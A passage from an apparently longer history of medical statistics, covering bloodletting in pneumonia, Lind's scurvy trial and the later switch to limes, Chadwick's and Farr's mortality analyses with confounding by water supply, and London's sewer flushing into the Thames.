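The difference between bleeding and diet alone is nearly 13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from about 3 to 22, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Dietl had not shown that the groups were alike. The editorial quotes another editor, who asked whether the patients were old or young, well or badly fed, in good air or bad, and whether they fell ill during an epidemic. *The Experience of Various Kinds of Treatment in Pneumonia*, a paper from 1855, collected some 7,000 cases and found death rates from 3 to 31 per cent, depending partly on age, sex and other illnesses.

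Suppose, based on those rates, that 3 per cent of low-risk patients and 31 per cent of high-risk patients die whatever the treatment. To produce Dietl's result, about 61 per cent of the patients he bled would have to be high-risk, against about 16 per cent of those on diet alone. That is a big imbalance, but it is possible if doctors chose the treatment by looking at the patient.

Counts from Leipzig show how the choice of patients could instead make bleeding look beneficial. In *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857), Wunderlich reported that 3 of 47 patients treated by bleeding had died (6 per cent), against 13 of 76 who lost no blood (17 per cent). He had left out patients who were already dying when they arrived. But if his colleagues chose stronger patients for bleeding, as cautious doctors did, those patients would have done better anyway. A wider comparison, in which he also counted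 nosebleeds and menstruation as blood loss, likewise favoured bleeding.

Dietl's later figures were harder to explain away. *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia*, an 1853 summary, covers 750 patients treated between 1847 and 1850 in a Vienna hospital that had not bled anyone for pneumonia since 1844. Sixty-nine died, or 9 per cent, but all of the patients without complications, about 360, survived. The series has no comparison group, but it was enough to refute the claim that severe pneumonia was generally fatal without bleeding. Dietl admitted that many patients who were not bled struggled almost unbearably for breath, and that bleeding did relieve them for a while.

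*The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) pooled hospital figures, most of them European. Of 2,648 patients who were bled, 19.9 per cent died, against 12.8 per cent of 3,486 who were not. Brabin warns that the patients who were not bled were mostly treated later, and that the hospitals defined pneumonia differently. One hospital also accounts for much of the gap. At the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary, 222 of 648 patients died from 1839 to 1849, when the hospital used bleeding. Excluding these 648 patients, the death rate after bleeding falls to about 15 per cent.

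A fairer comparison comes from a Stockholm hospital that bled its patients from 1840 to 1847 and then stopped. About two-thirds of the patients in each period had no complications. The death rate was 11.5 per cent with bleeding and 10.2 per cent without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Together, these counts give no good evidence that routine bleeding saved lives. They give some evidence that heavy bleeding caused deaths, but they don't show how large the harm was. Brabin thinks that an early, moderate bleeding might even have helped a few patients, because bacteria need iron and blood contains a lot of it.

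In the seventeenth century van Helmont had already proposed a much better method, which was to divide fever patients at random and bleed only one group, so that neither the doctor's judgment nor the patient's strength affected who was bled. Brabin found no record that anyone tried it, and no one has yet run a randomized trial of bleeding in pneumonia.

### Why bleeding declined slowly

Because the counts were open to dispute, a doctor who believed in bleeding could explain them without giving up his belief. The editor who printed Dietl's table in 1852 accepted that bleeding everyone was worse than bleeding no one, but argued that bleeding was valuable when doctors chose the right patients. He said that by bleeding fewer people, doctors had made its benefits "even more conspicuous". In *Letter from Prof. Flint*, Flint complained about a critic who dismissed the 750 Vienna patients by saying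 most had "congestive pneumonia". The critic had not described this type of pneumonia and had no recorded cases of it.

Other defenders argued that the diseases had changed. They believed people had once suffered from violent inflammations that called for bleeding, but now had weaker forms in which they could not bear the loss of blood. William Alison, a senior Edinburgh physician, defended this view against his younger colleague John Hughes Bennett. *Stimulation vs. Depletion*, an American defence of the same idea, says that the decline of bleeding "followed, and not preceded, the change" in disease.

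This allowed doctors to give up bleeding without admitting that they or their teachers had harmed anyone. The idea was plausible, since diseases do change: scarlet fever became much less deadly in Britain late in the century. But its defenders inferred the change largely from bleeding no longer seeming to work, which was what they were trying to explain. Louis's figures also count against the idea, because his first patients fell ill in the 1820s, when pneumonia was supposedly still of the strong kind, and early bleeding did not save them.

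Professional rivalry made it harder for regular doctors to give up bleeding. Homoeopaths, who gave medicines diluted almost to nothing, mocked them for it. Dietl had reported the same death rate under homoeopathy as under diet alone, and the 1852 editorial cited this as proof that homoeopathic doses had no effect. The same figures showed a lower death rate under diet alone than under bleeding. Drakman quotes the historian John Harley Warner, who found that competition of this kind contributed to the decline of bleeding but also led regular physicians to cling to it as a symbol of their profession.

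Bennett's case suggests that a new theory could change a doctor's mind before he had numbers to support it. In *Treatment of Inflammation* (1864), Bennett recalled that his research on inflammation had made him doubt bleeding eighteen years earlier. He had come to believe that inflammation began in the tissues outside the blood vessels. He reasoned that once fluid had filled the air spaces of the lung, the body had to break it down and clear it, and that bleeding sapped the strength needed to do so. Yet in 1852, according to *Rules for Bleeding in Pneumonia*, he still thought that a very early bleeding would often cut the disease short. By 1865 he also had numbers. In *On the Treatment of Pneumonia by Restoratives*, he reported treating 129 patients with nourishment and support, of whom only four died, all with complications. He published these results because other doctors were trying to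 bring bleeding back.

Some doctors continued to recommend bleeding. *Propriety of Bleeding in Acute Disease* (1876) describes a Mr Mitchell, who had recorded deaths for a large insurance company for thirty years. He noticed how many robust young people died of pneumonia and concluded that their doctors had neglected to bleed them early. His records covered only deaths, so he could not know from them how many similar people had survived without bleeding. In 1892 William Osler, the author of the leading medical textbook of the time, wrote that the profession had bled too much in the first half of the century and "certainly bled too little" since (quoted in Hektoen International, 2021). Brabin traces the advice through later editions until 1947, by which time doctors were advised to use bleeding to relieve pressure in the veins when the heart was failing.

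### Lind's twelve sailors

Nearly a century before Louis's book, a Scottish naval surgeon compared treatments for scurvy and got a much clearer answer. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to make collagen, the protein that holds skin, gums and blood vessels together. Sailors who lived for months on biscuit and salt meat became weak, their gums rotted and spots appeared on their skin. On one ship in Lord Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s, at least 380 of 510 men died of it.

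James Lind began his trial aboard HMS *Salisbury* on 20 May 1747. In his account, reprinted in *Nutrition Classics*, he chose twelve patients whose cases were "as similar as I could have them" and kept them in the same part of the ship on the same basic diet. He divided them into six pairs. One pair drank a quart of cider a day. Another took elixir of vitriol (diluted sulphuric acid with alcohol and spices), and a third took vinegar. Two of the sickest men drank sea water. Another pair took a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with barley water soured with tamarinds. The last two men each ate two oranges and a lemon a day until the fruit ran out after six days. By then one was fit for duty. The other recovered better than anyone else in his condition, and Lind appointed him nurse to the rest.

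Lind's trial could be informative with only twelve patients because scurvy, unlike most pneumonia, does not clear up by itself. A sailor gets worse on a diet without vitamin C but improves within days of eating citrus fruit. Luck could still have produced Lind's result. If the treatments had made no difference and he had assigned them by lot, the two patients given citrus would have recovered best in one trial in 66, and some pair given the same treatment would have done so in one in 11. But Lind knew of many earlier reports that lemons cured scurvy, which made luck a much less likely explanation.

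Lind's explanation of scurvy was wrong. In *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), he named moisture as the main predisposing cause. He believed that in cold, damp conditions the skin could not perspire properly, and the body became overloaded with watery humour that it should have expelled. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)*, a modern historical study, adds that he thought of scurvy as a disease of faulty digestion and never as a dietary deficiency. He recommended "a pure dry air" along with green vegetables of almost any sort.

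The theory had little to do with Lind's use of lemons. Ulrich Tröhler, writing for the James Lind Library, notes that Lind gave no reason for choosing his six treatments and that lemon juice was already an old remedy. Tröhler suspects that Lind worked out a theory partly to win respect from other physicians. Lind wrote in 1772 that nobody was likely to discover a cure for scurvy from a preconceived hypothesis.

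### Syrup, malt and limes

Lind could not learn from the trial what in the fruit had cured his sailors, and he needed to know this to preserve it. Because fresh lemons rot on a long voyage, he recommended straining the juice and heating it over nearly boiling water for several hours until it thickened into a syrup, called a rob. Two dozen oranges made about five ounces of rob. He wrote that a quart bottle could hold the "acid, and virtues" of twelve dozen lemons or oranges.

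Heating lemon juice to make a rob, or concentrate, made it more acidic but destroyed much of the vitamin C. A surgeon who tasted the rob would have thought it stronger than the fruit. People mistook the juice's sourness for what cured scurvy, when it only accompanied the vitamin that did. Vitamin C is also an acid, ascorbic acid, but it makes up only about a hundredth of the acid in lemon juice, and nearly all the rest is citric acid.

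Lind's own trial contained evidence against the idea that acid cured scurvy. Cider, vitriol, vinegar and the tamarind drink are all acidic, as are oranges and lemons, so ten of his twelve sailors took acid in some form, but only the two who ate the fruit recovered quickly. This was a discriminating test, one on which rival theories predict different results. If acid cured scurvy, the men on vitriol should have recovered too. But people could read the trial this way only if they were asking what the active ingredient was, and Lind had set it up to compare remedies. He does not seem to have tested his rob against fresh fruit before recommending it.

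Later observers tried the rob, saw no benefit, and reasonably lost interest. The navy turned to wort, an infusion of malt that was cheap and easy to store. David Macbride championed it on the theory that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction. Captain James Cook praised wort after a voyage on which his crew had almost no scurvy, but he had also collected fresh vegetables whenever he could. Lind gave wort to 130 patients for a fortnight, kept them away from fruit and greens, and published a vague verdict that wort's supporters could take as approval.

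According to Tröhler, lemon juice gained acceptance through use at sea. In 1793 a fleet carrying juice preserved with alcohol reached Madras without scurvy after nineteen weeks without stopping at a port. Two years later the physician Gilbert Blane persuaded the Admiralty to issue juice generously. Lind had seen 1,146 cases of scurvy in his first two years at the naval hospital at Haslar, but the hospital received two from the fleet in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars. Lemon juice was by then a practical success on a very large scale, although nobody knew why it worked.

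In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Officials had little reason to worry, since people used the words "lemon juice" and "lime juice" almost interchangeably. Anyone who thought acidity was the active property would have expected limes, which were at least as sour, to work at least as well. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London tested the juices on animals and found that fresh lime juice gave only about a quarter of the protection of fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless.

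For years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors ate fresh food in port. Polar explorers had no such protection, and scurvy crippled George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76 although the crews had taken lime juice through the winter. An official inquiry blamed the sledging parties for leaving the juice behind. Other doctors concluded instead that juice did not prevent scurvy at all, and some blamed tainted tinned meat. Scurvy returned on Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition in 1901–04, and it seems to have struck his last one too, in 1912, as the James Lind Library's page *Lind J (1753)* notes. By then a good remedy had lost much of its reputation because people had altered it.

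A captain who gave his men fresh lemons in 1800 protected them from scurvy whatever he believed about humours or acids, because the fruit contained vitamin C. Changing the remedy was risky, because his theory was wrong about which changes were harmless. The navy tested juice preserved in alcohol for nineteen weeks at sea, and it worked. The switch to limes had no such trial. Giving lemons to six men with scurvy and limes to another six might have exposed the mistake within weeks.

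The officials who bought limes thought they were repeating the lemon remedy. To repeat a remedy, people have to know which differences matter. Without a correct theory, they can only copy as much as possible, using the same fruit from the same place and preparing it the same way. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which let scientists compare foods without waiting for the disease to break out on an expedition. Chemists isolated vitamin C about twenty-five years later. After that, a ship's doctor could replace the lemon with a tablet and know how much vitamin C it contained.

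## Death registers: Chadwick's tables and Farr's law of elevation

Louis and Dietl could count only the patients in their own hospitals. From 1837 local registrars recorded nearly every death in England and Wales, including the person's name, sex, age, occupation, and time, place and cause of death. Reformers could now compare whole towns, and the results seemed to support the miasma theory. People died younger in filthy districts than in clean ones. In the cholera epidemic of 1849, London's death rate fell so steadily with height above the Thames that William Farr wrote a formula relating the two.

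### Chadwick's inquiry

In 1839 Edwin Chadwick, secretary of the commission that ran poor relief, began a national inquiry into the health of labourers. He wrote to doctors, town officials and clergymen, and much of what they sent back was anecdote. When he extended the inquiry to Scotland in 1840, William Alison, the Edinburgh physician who later defended bleeding, objected that few Scottish doctors thought filth was the main cause of fever, and he himself blamed poverty.

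In *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics*, Hanley (2002) argues that this quarrel led Chadwick to collect the figures that made his report famous. If poverty was the main cause of early death, badly paid people should die young wherever they lived, but if filth was, a labourer in a clean place should outlive one in a dirty place.

In August 1840 Chadwick asked the General Register Office how long people of different classes lived. The office did not sort deaths by class, so he asked his local correspondents to go through the registers and assign each death to one of three groups: gentry and professional men, tradesmen and farmers, or labourers. He offered to pay expenses for some of them, and he scolded a Leeds doctor who wanted more time. The figures eventually covered more than 25,000 deaths.

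Chadwick's best-known comparison was between Manchester and rural Rutland. The average age at death was 17 for Manchester labourers and 52 for Rutland gentry. It was 38 for both Manchester gentry and Rutland labourers, even though the Rutland labourers were among the worst-paid workers in the country and earned no more than half as much as Manchester factory workers.

Chadwick also had comparisons between more similar groups. Textile workers in two neighbouring parishes near Bradford had different death rates, though they did the same work in the same kind of factory for the same hours and pay. In Bath, gentry and tradesmen in the worse districts died younger than people of their own class in the better ones. The middle classes of Bath as a whole lived nearly as long as Wiltshire farmers, which suggested that towns need not be unhealthy.

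In his *Report on the Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population* (1842), Chadwick concluded that "atmospheric impurities" from decomposing matter, together with damp, filth and overcrowding, caused or spread disease throughout the kingdom. He wrote that disease became rarer and milder where drainage, cleaning and ventilation removed these conditions, and that good wages and plenty of food gave no protection. He believed that filth and bad ventilation killed more people each year than the country had lost in any modern war. He thought reform could lengthen labourers' lives by at least 13 years.

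The most important remedies on Chadwick's list were drainage, the removal of refuse and a better water supply. He also wanted better ventilation in workplaces and a medical officer for each district. He valued water mainly for cleaning. It could carry refuse away through sewers for a twentieth or a thirtieth of the cost of carting, and people could not keep clean without it. He did not mention disease from drinking foul water in any of his listed conclusions.

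The tables were fairly good evidence that where people lived affected how long they lived. They were much weaker evidence that bad air was the cause, because a filthy district usually had bad water and crowded rooms as well. Much of what doctors called "fever" was typhus, which body lice carry, or typhoid, which spreads the same way as cholera. Chadwick's comparisons could not distinguish these routes from spread through bad air.

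Alison tested the role of air more directly by looking at tall Edinburgh buildings where the poorest tenants lived on the top two floors and better-off people lived below. He reasoned that miasma should be thickest near the ground, yet the people at the top caught fever more often. This is some evidence against the miasma theory, but the people at the top were also poorer and may have been the most crowded. Hanley concludes that neither man separated the effects of poverty from those of filth.

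### Why average age at death misleads

Chadwick added up the ages of everyone who had died in a group and divided by the number of deaths. The result depends on how dangerous a place is, but also on how many young people live there. Suppose that two towns each have 10,000 people. In both, 50 of every 1,000 children die each year, at an average age of 2, and 20 of every 1,000 adults die, at an average age of 60. The only difference is that one town has more children:

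| | Young town | Old town |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Adults | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Deaths of children | 150 | 50 |
| Deaths of adults | 140 | 180 |
| Average age at death | 30 | 47 |

The towns are equally healthy, but people in one seem to live 17 years longer. A growing factory town full of young couples and babies would look deadly by this measure even if its residents faced no extra risk.

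The actuary F. G. P. Neison made this objection at the Statistical Society of London in January 1844, a month after Chadwick had defended his method there. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) describes Neison's solution, which was to calculate what each district's average age at death would have been if its population had London's mix of ages. In the example above, if the young town had the old town's mix of ages, its average would rise from 30 to 47 and the difference would disappear. Statisticians call this direct standardization and still use it to compare death rates between countries.

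Chadwick replied that infants suffered most from insanitary conditions, so a measure that gave their deaths great weight was a good one. Hanley has some sympathy with him, because about 15 per cent of infants died and Chadwick, unlike many of his contemporaries, did not think this inevitable. But his reply doesn't answer Neison, because in the example the averages differ even though children run the same risk in both towns.

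Hanley's stronger defence is that Chadwick had nothing much better to use. In 1840 and 1841 Farr himself was estimating life expectancy as the reciprocal of the death rate, so if one person in 50 died each year, he took it to be 50 years. That is correct only if the size and age mix of the population stay the same, and England's population was growing quickly. In 1843 Farr published his first life table, which used the number of people living at each age as well as the number dying. Life tables confirmed that big towns were deadlier than the countryside. Chadwick's averages distorted a real difference, and doctors continued to use them long after Neison's criticism.

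### Farr's study of the 1849 epidemic

Cholera killed 53,293 people in England and Wales in 1849. Farr's 1852 report on the epidemic had a 100-page introduction and about 300 pages of tables, charts and maps. *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001) describes how Farr looked for effects of age, sex, temperature, rainfall, wind, crowding, property values and even the day of the week. Doctors at the time considered his work authoritative and Snow's clever but flawed.

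Farr noticed that the deaths were concentrated in a few places. As Tulodziecki recounts, 46,592 of them occurred in just 134 of the 623 registration districts, and cholera was three times as deadly on the coast as inland. It also became less deadly further up the rivers. Farr then grouped London's 38 districts by their average height above the high-water mark of the Thames, in steps of 20 feet that he called terraces. He found that he could roughly reproduce the death rates by dividing the lowest terrace's rate, 102 per 10,000, by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6:

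| Terrace | Height in feet | Districts | Cholera deaths per 10,000 people | 102 ÷ terrace number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 20 | 16 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 20–40 | 7 | 65 | 51 |
| 3 | 40–60 | 8 | 34 | 34 |
| 4 | 60–80 | 3 | 27 | 26 |
| 5 | 80–100 | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| 6 | 100 | 1 | 17 | 17 |

The remaining district was Hampstead, at about 350 feet. On the same scale, it would be on the eighteenth terrace, with about 6 deaths per 10,000. It actually had 8, or 7 excluding a visitor who had caught cholera elsewhere.

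Farr also wanted a formula for any height. He first tried a simple inverse rule, by which halving the height doubles the death rate. This worked between 100 feet, where the rate was 17, and 50 feet, where it was 34. But close to the river the predicted rates became far too high, and at river level the rule gave an infinite number of deaths. He therefore added a constant:

c = c′(e′ + a) ÷ (e + a)

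Here c is the number of cholera deaths per 10,000 people at a height of e feet above high water, c′ is the death rate at a greater height e′, and a is the constant, also in feet. To find a, Farr used the death rates at river level (177) and at 90 feet (22):

a = (90 × 22 − 0 × 177) ÷ (177 − 22) ≈ 12.8.

He rounded this to 13. With the rate at 90 feet as the reference point, the formula becomes c = 22 × 103 ÷ (e + 13), or 2,266 ÷ (e + 13).

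| Height in feet | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths per 10,000 | 177 | 102 | 65 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 7 |
| Farr's formula | 174 | 99 | 53 | 36 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 6 |

(Farr's printed summary, which Eyler repeats, has 34 for the formula at 50 feet, but the correct answer is 36.)

Farr added 13 feet to the ground's elevation because that number fitted the deaths, without measuring how high above the ground Londoners lived. He explained the addition by the height of their houses. If people spent their days and nights 13 feet above the ground on average, deaths would be exactly in inverse proportion to the height at which they lived.

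The result fit Farr's zymotic theory very well. He described the river, docks and wet soil of low-lying London as a great basin of rotting matter. He expected the vapour from it to thin with height, so cholera should decline quickly just above the river and more slowly higher up. The theory did not predict the number 13 or this particular curve.

The fit is a little less impressive than it looks. Farr used two of the eight observations to set the constant, so the formula was bound to match them closely. The three highest points come from only four districts. The averages also hide a lot of variation. The General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, an edited version of Farr's report, gives rates ranging from 68 to 181 deaths per 10,000 for five districts that all lay within a few feet of the river's high-water level. Still, the 19 lowest districts had three times the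 death rate of the 19 highest, and the decline between them was fairly regular, which chance is unlikely to explain.

### Attempts to confirm the law

Farr repeated the comparison using London's smaller sub-districts and concluded that it "entirely confirms" his law, although the lowest ground now looked somewhat less deadly. This was a weak test because he was dividing the same deaths in the same city into smaller groups.

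Liverpool provided a better test. At Farr's request William Duncan, the city's medical officer of health, grouped its districts by height. Eyler reports that cholera there also obeyed the law. Duncan was more cautious. *Law of Cholera*, a journal note from 1854, quotes him as writing that the results "distinctly point to a relation" between height and mortality, which falls short of confirming the formula. Liverpool's low ground also lay beside a tidal river, so the test could not show whether height itself mattered.

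The next epidemic gave Farr's supporters new data. *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation*, also from 1854, lists death rates from early in the epidemic of 31, 16, 11, 4 and 3 per 100,000 on the first five terraces in London. The first three are almost exactly 31 divided by 1, 2 and 3, but the next two are about half what that pattern predicts. Marylebone, at 100 feet, had a rate of 13, while the pattern predicts about 5. These rates come from few deaths, so the differences may not mean much.

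The pattern still looked strong at the end of the 1854 epidemic. *Results of the Cholera in 1854*, published the following year, claims that an insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set prices for 1854. It suggests a premium of £12 to insure a life for £1,000 against the epidemic if the person lived less than 20 feet above the river, and £2 if they lived at 100 feet or more. But Tulodziecki notes that later epidemics did not fit the law. Farr adjusted it and kept using it, even after he came to accept that cholera spread mainly through water.

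Other investigators looked for the harmful matter itself. The chemist Robert Angus Smith moved to Manchester in 1843, and Reed, who has written about his life, says the city's smoke and squalor greatly influenced his later work on air and disinfectants. Smith collected the moisture that condensed from the air of a crowded room and left it for a few days. It became a thick, sticky mass that smelled of animal matter. Under the microscope he saw plant-like growths in it, and later many tiny creatures. He took this as proof that the air had contained organic matter, since the creatures had found something to feed on.

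Smith also measured how much permanganate, a purple chemical, different samples of air could decolourize. Organic matter removes the colour, and town air removed more of it than sea or mountain air. His *On the Air of Towns*, which the bookseller Sotheran's dates to 1859, was an early attempt to quantify the difference.

Smith's results gave the miasma theory some support, because he found more organic matter in town air, as its followers had claimed. But sulphurous gases from coal smoke also decolourize permanganate, so the test did not measure organic matter alone. More importantly, neither experiment showed that breathing this matter made anyone ill. To connect the air with cholera, Smith would have had to find people who breathed the same air but drank different water.

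### Why a false theory fitted so well

Farr's report contained most of what he needed to explain his law in another way. He had also grouped the 38 districts by the source of their water:

| Source of water | Districts | Average height in feet | Cholera deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith | 6 | 105 | 15 |
| The New River and the rivers Lea and Ravensbourne | 20 | 42 | 48 |
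| Thames in London, from Battersea to Waterloo Bridge | 12 | 5 | 123 |

The people on the lowest ground also drank the water most contaminated with sewage, so height above the river was a proxy for how much sewage people drank. Companies that served the low districts south of the river pumped water from the tidal Thames in the middle of London, where sewers emptied into it. Low ground was also hard to drain, so cesspools leaked into nearby wells and ditches. Some people took their water from these wells and ditches in Rotherhithe, which had the highest death rate, at 205 per 10,000.

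This can still happen. In *Elevation and cholera*, a study of the 2008–09 epidemic in Harare, Zimbabwe, Luque Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues (2012) explain that in African cities without working sewers, rain washes filth into the lower parts of town, where it can easily contaminate shallow wells.

Farr knew that the low ground had bad water. He wrote that every town on a river received the refuse of the towns above it, and he left open whether the cholera poison entered the body through air or water. But he thought of polluted water mostly as a source of polluted air. He used estimates of how much water evaporated from the Thames and described the river as "breathing incessantly into the vast sleeping city tainted vapors".

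He even tried to separate height from water, by dividing each of the three water groups into a lower and a higher half. The last column below applies his formula to the average height of each half:

| Source of water | Average height in feet | Observed deaths per 10,000 | Farr's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames upstream | 35 | 19 | 47 |
| Thames upstream | 175 | 11 | 12 |
| New River, Lea and Ravensbourne | 24 | 59 | 61 |
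| New River, Lea and Ravensbourne | about 60 | 37 | 31 |
| Thames in London | ½ | 168 | 168 |
| Thames in London | 10 | 77 | 99 |

Farr pointed out that more people died in the lower half of every group, and concluded that height mattered whatever the water. But the first row is a serious problem for his law, because people there lived fairly low down but drank cleaner water, and they died at less than half the rate his formula gives. This suggests that low ground was much less dangerous when people had better water. It doesn't prove that water was the cause, since the row covers only a few districts and the group that drank upstream water was also the wealthiest.

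Westminster was another reason to doubt that elevation explained the death rates. It had the lowest rate of the nine lowest-lying districts, 68 per 10,000. The Chelsea company supplied it with filtered Thames water, while the other eight districts got unfiltered Thames water from the Lambeth and Southwark companies.

Farr sensibly put height first because, he wrote, it had "a more constant relation" with cholera deaths than anything else he had examined. But he could measure a district's height in feet, whereas he knew its water supply only roughly, by company. Some districts had two or more companies, and some residents used wells. A well-measured proxy can easily match the deaths better than a badly measured real cause.

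He had also checked whether wealth could explain the pattern. The poorer half of London's districts had about twice the cholera death rate of the richer half. But among ten districts less than ten feet above the river, the five richest had a higher death rate than the five poorest, 151 per 10,000 against 122. Farr concluded that much of the apparent effect of wealth came from height. He could have used the same reasoning to ask how much of the effect of height came from water.

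Statisticians in Paris made a related mistake after the epidemic of 1832. More people had died on one side of a street in Chaillot than on the other, and they blamed the difference on wealth, because workers lived on one side and well-off families on the other. *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (El Karoui, Hadji and Kaakai, 2021) cites a later reanalysis that traced the difference to polluted water from the Seine, which only one side of the street received.

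Farr's law described a real pattern in the deaths, but Farr was mistaken about what caused it. There were physical reasons why London's lowest districts had its worst water, so the pattern was more than the "remarkable coincidence" Snow thought it was.

### Height and water in the same analysis

In *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004) reanalysed data for Farr's 38 districts using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of death change with one factor while the others stay the same. Of the eight factors they tested, elevation, water supply and the poor rate (a local tax that paid for poor relief) each had a separate, statistically significant effect. Based on the size of the effects, they argue that water supply most deserved further investigation.

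Two districts with the same water company could still differ in how badly their wells leaked or how many people used them, and lower districts would usually be worse off. If the analysis includes only the company, these differences will look like an effect of height, so the result doesn't show that height protected people by giving them cleaner air.

The statistical significance may also be overstated. Cholera deaths come in clusters, because one contaminated well or water main can infect hundreds of people. *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866*, a modern study of 307 towns, found that the number of deaths varied too much between towns for the usual statistical models, so it examined whether each town's death rate had reached one per 1,000 instead. Nobody can separate the effects of height and water on London's deaths very precisely, because the two were so closely linked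 and there were only 38 districts.

Bingham and colleagues believe that logistic regression would have changed Farr's conclusion. It might have made him take water more seriously, but he already had a table in which water made a large difference, and he could explain it by saying that foul water gave off foul air. A better estimate of water's effect would not have shown whether people were drinking the poison or breathing it.

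This might not have mattered to an insurer, because height was a useful guide to who was likely to die as long as low ground went with bad water. But a reformer had to decide what to change, and one who believed Farr's explanation might move families uphill, or try to clean the air around them, without changing their water. To find out whether that would protect them, investigators needed to compare people who lived side by side but got their water from different places, as Snow did in south London in 1854.

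## Works built against bad air: where they helped and where they harmed

Reformers did not wait for Snow's comparison. By 1854 they had spent years emptying cesspools, flushing sewers and deodorizing drains to clean the air. Some of these measures saved lives and others probably cost them, because of the way filth, smell and disease are connected:

```
                             +--> smell
waste from infected people --|
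                             +--> microbes --> water, food, hands --> disease
```

Removing waste completely gets rid of both the smell and the microbes. Covering up the smell leaves the microbes, and washing the waste into drinking water spreads them. A believer in miasma had good reason to do all three, since each improved the air for somebody.

### Flushing the sewers into the Thames

Before 1815 Londoners could not legally connect their house drains to the sewers. They kept their sewage in cesspits, and workers called nightmen carted it away. By the late 1840s the Metropolitan Commission of Sewers, whose members included Edwin Chadwick, was urging householders to connect. Halliday (1997), in *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*, explains that Chadwick thought house drains more urgent than main sewers because they took the smell out of the home. As a result, Londoners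 began sending their sewage into the river long before there was any system to keep it out.

The old sewers were not steep enough to carry solid matter, which settled and rotted under the streets. In *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* (1851), the journalist Henry Mayhew describes how workmen cleared it. They loosened the deposit with rakes, shut a gate across the sewer until water built up behind it, then opened the gate suddenly. Flushing cost 8 pence a cubic yard, compared with 7 shillings for digging the deposit out and carting it away at night.

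By February 1849, according to *Cleansing the City* (Allen, 2008), the commission's men had flushed more than 290 miles of sewer and removed about 79,483 cubic yards of deposit, nearly all of which went into the Thames. Removing it by cart would have cost about £25,000 more. One of the workmen told Mayhew that they cleaned the open ditches by letting the mud and water run into the river, and his companion added that people would drink it.

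Chadwick knew that the river was getting dirtier. *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866* quotes his view that this harm was "of almost inappreciable magnitude" compared with the illness caused by keeping filth in crowded districts. Accepting a dirtier river made sense if people caught cholera by breathing, because air disperses more easily over a wide river than in a narrow court. But several water companies pumped their water from the same stretch of river.

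Cholera killed 6,536 Londoners in the epidemic of 1832 and 14,137 in that of 1848–49. The death rate rose from roughly 40 to roughly 60 per 10,000. Halliday writes that Snow blamed the flushing of the sewers for making the second epidemic worse, but Halliday cites a Board of Health report. The 79,483 cubic yards flushed out probably did less harm than one might expect from the volume. Much of the deposit was street mud, a lot of it had been in the sewers for a long time, and the men had washed it out months before the summer of 1849, when most of the deaths occurred. Fresh sewage from newly connected houses was more dangerous, and it reached the river every day.

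Two provincial towns show the effect of the water more clearly. In *Cholera and the Water Supply*, Snow compared the epidemics of 1832 and 1849 in Exeter and Hull, which both changed their water supply between the two outbreaks. Exeter replaced polluted water with clean water and almost escaped the second epidemic. Hull replaced a clean but scarce supply with one contaminated by the town's own sewage, and suffered terribly.

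A town that didn't modernize could therefore be safer than one that did. *Cholera as a 'sanitary test'* suggests that places with cesspits and many scattered wells may have had fewer large outbreaks, because a leaking pit contaminates nearby wells but not a whole town's supply. Some Londoners objected to the new drains for a similar reason. Halliday cites an account of Shoreditch in 1859, where influential residents thought it better to live among overflowing cesspools than to pollute the Thames further.

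### Draining houses in the City of London

House drains could still help the people who lived above them. When John Simon became medical officer to the City of London, the old central district, in 1848, he believed that people caught cholera by inhaling it. In 1849 he had the police inspect 15,010 houses. They found offensive smells from bad drainage or other causes in 2,524 houses, and cellars used as cesspools in 21. In March 1850 the City had 5,914 houses with cesspools and 10,386 connected to the sewers. By 1854, according to Simon, only about a thousand remained unconnected.

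Cholera mortality in the City was 71 per cent lower in 1854 than in 1848–49, while deaths in London as a whole fell by about 24 per cent. Simon credited his own measures, and he may have been partly right, since removing cesspools stopped them from leaking into wells or overflowing into kitchens. But the City was one small district, and cholera often struck a place hard in one epidemic and lightly in the next. The City's sewage also went into the Thames, so some of the danger Simon removed from his district may have reached people elsewhere.

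Other claims from the time are weaker. In 1854 the General Board of Health, a national body that Chadwick had helped to run, reported that sewers had cut the annual death rate in Lambeth Square from 30 to 13 per 1,000. Undark's *The Forgotten Reformer Who Made Cities Livable* suggests that the board may have cherry-picked its examples. If the square had 400 residents, those rates would mean 12 deaths in one year and about 5 in another, a difference that could easily be due to chance or to different people moving in.

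### Lime, and then Bazalgette's sewers

By the summer of 1858 the smell of the Thames had become a nuisance. A surgeon warned the Court of Queen's Bench that the air endangered the lives of jurymen and lawyers and might give them malaria or typhus. Attendants at Parliament soaked the curtains in chloride of lime. Workmen spread lime on the mud at low tide and tipped it into the river near the sewer mouths, at a cost of about £1,500 a week. The lime reduced the smell a little, but it could not make the river safe to drink because the sewers kept adding waste.

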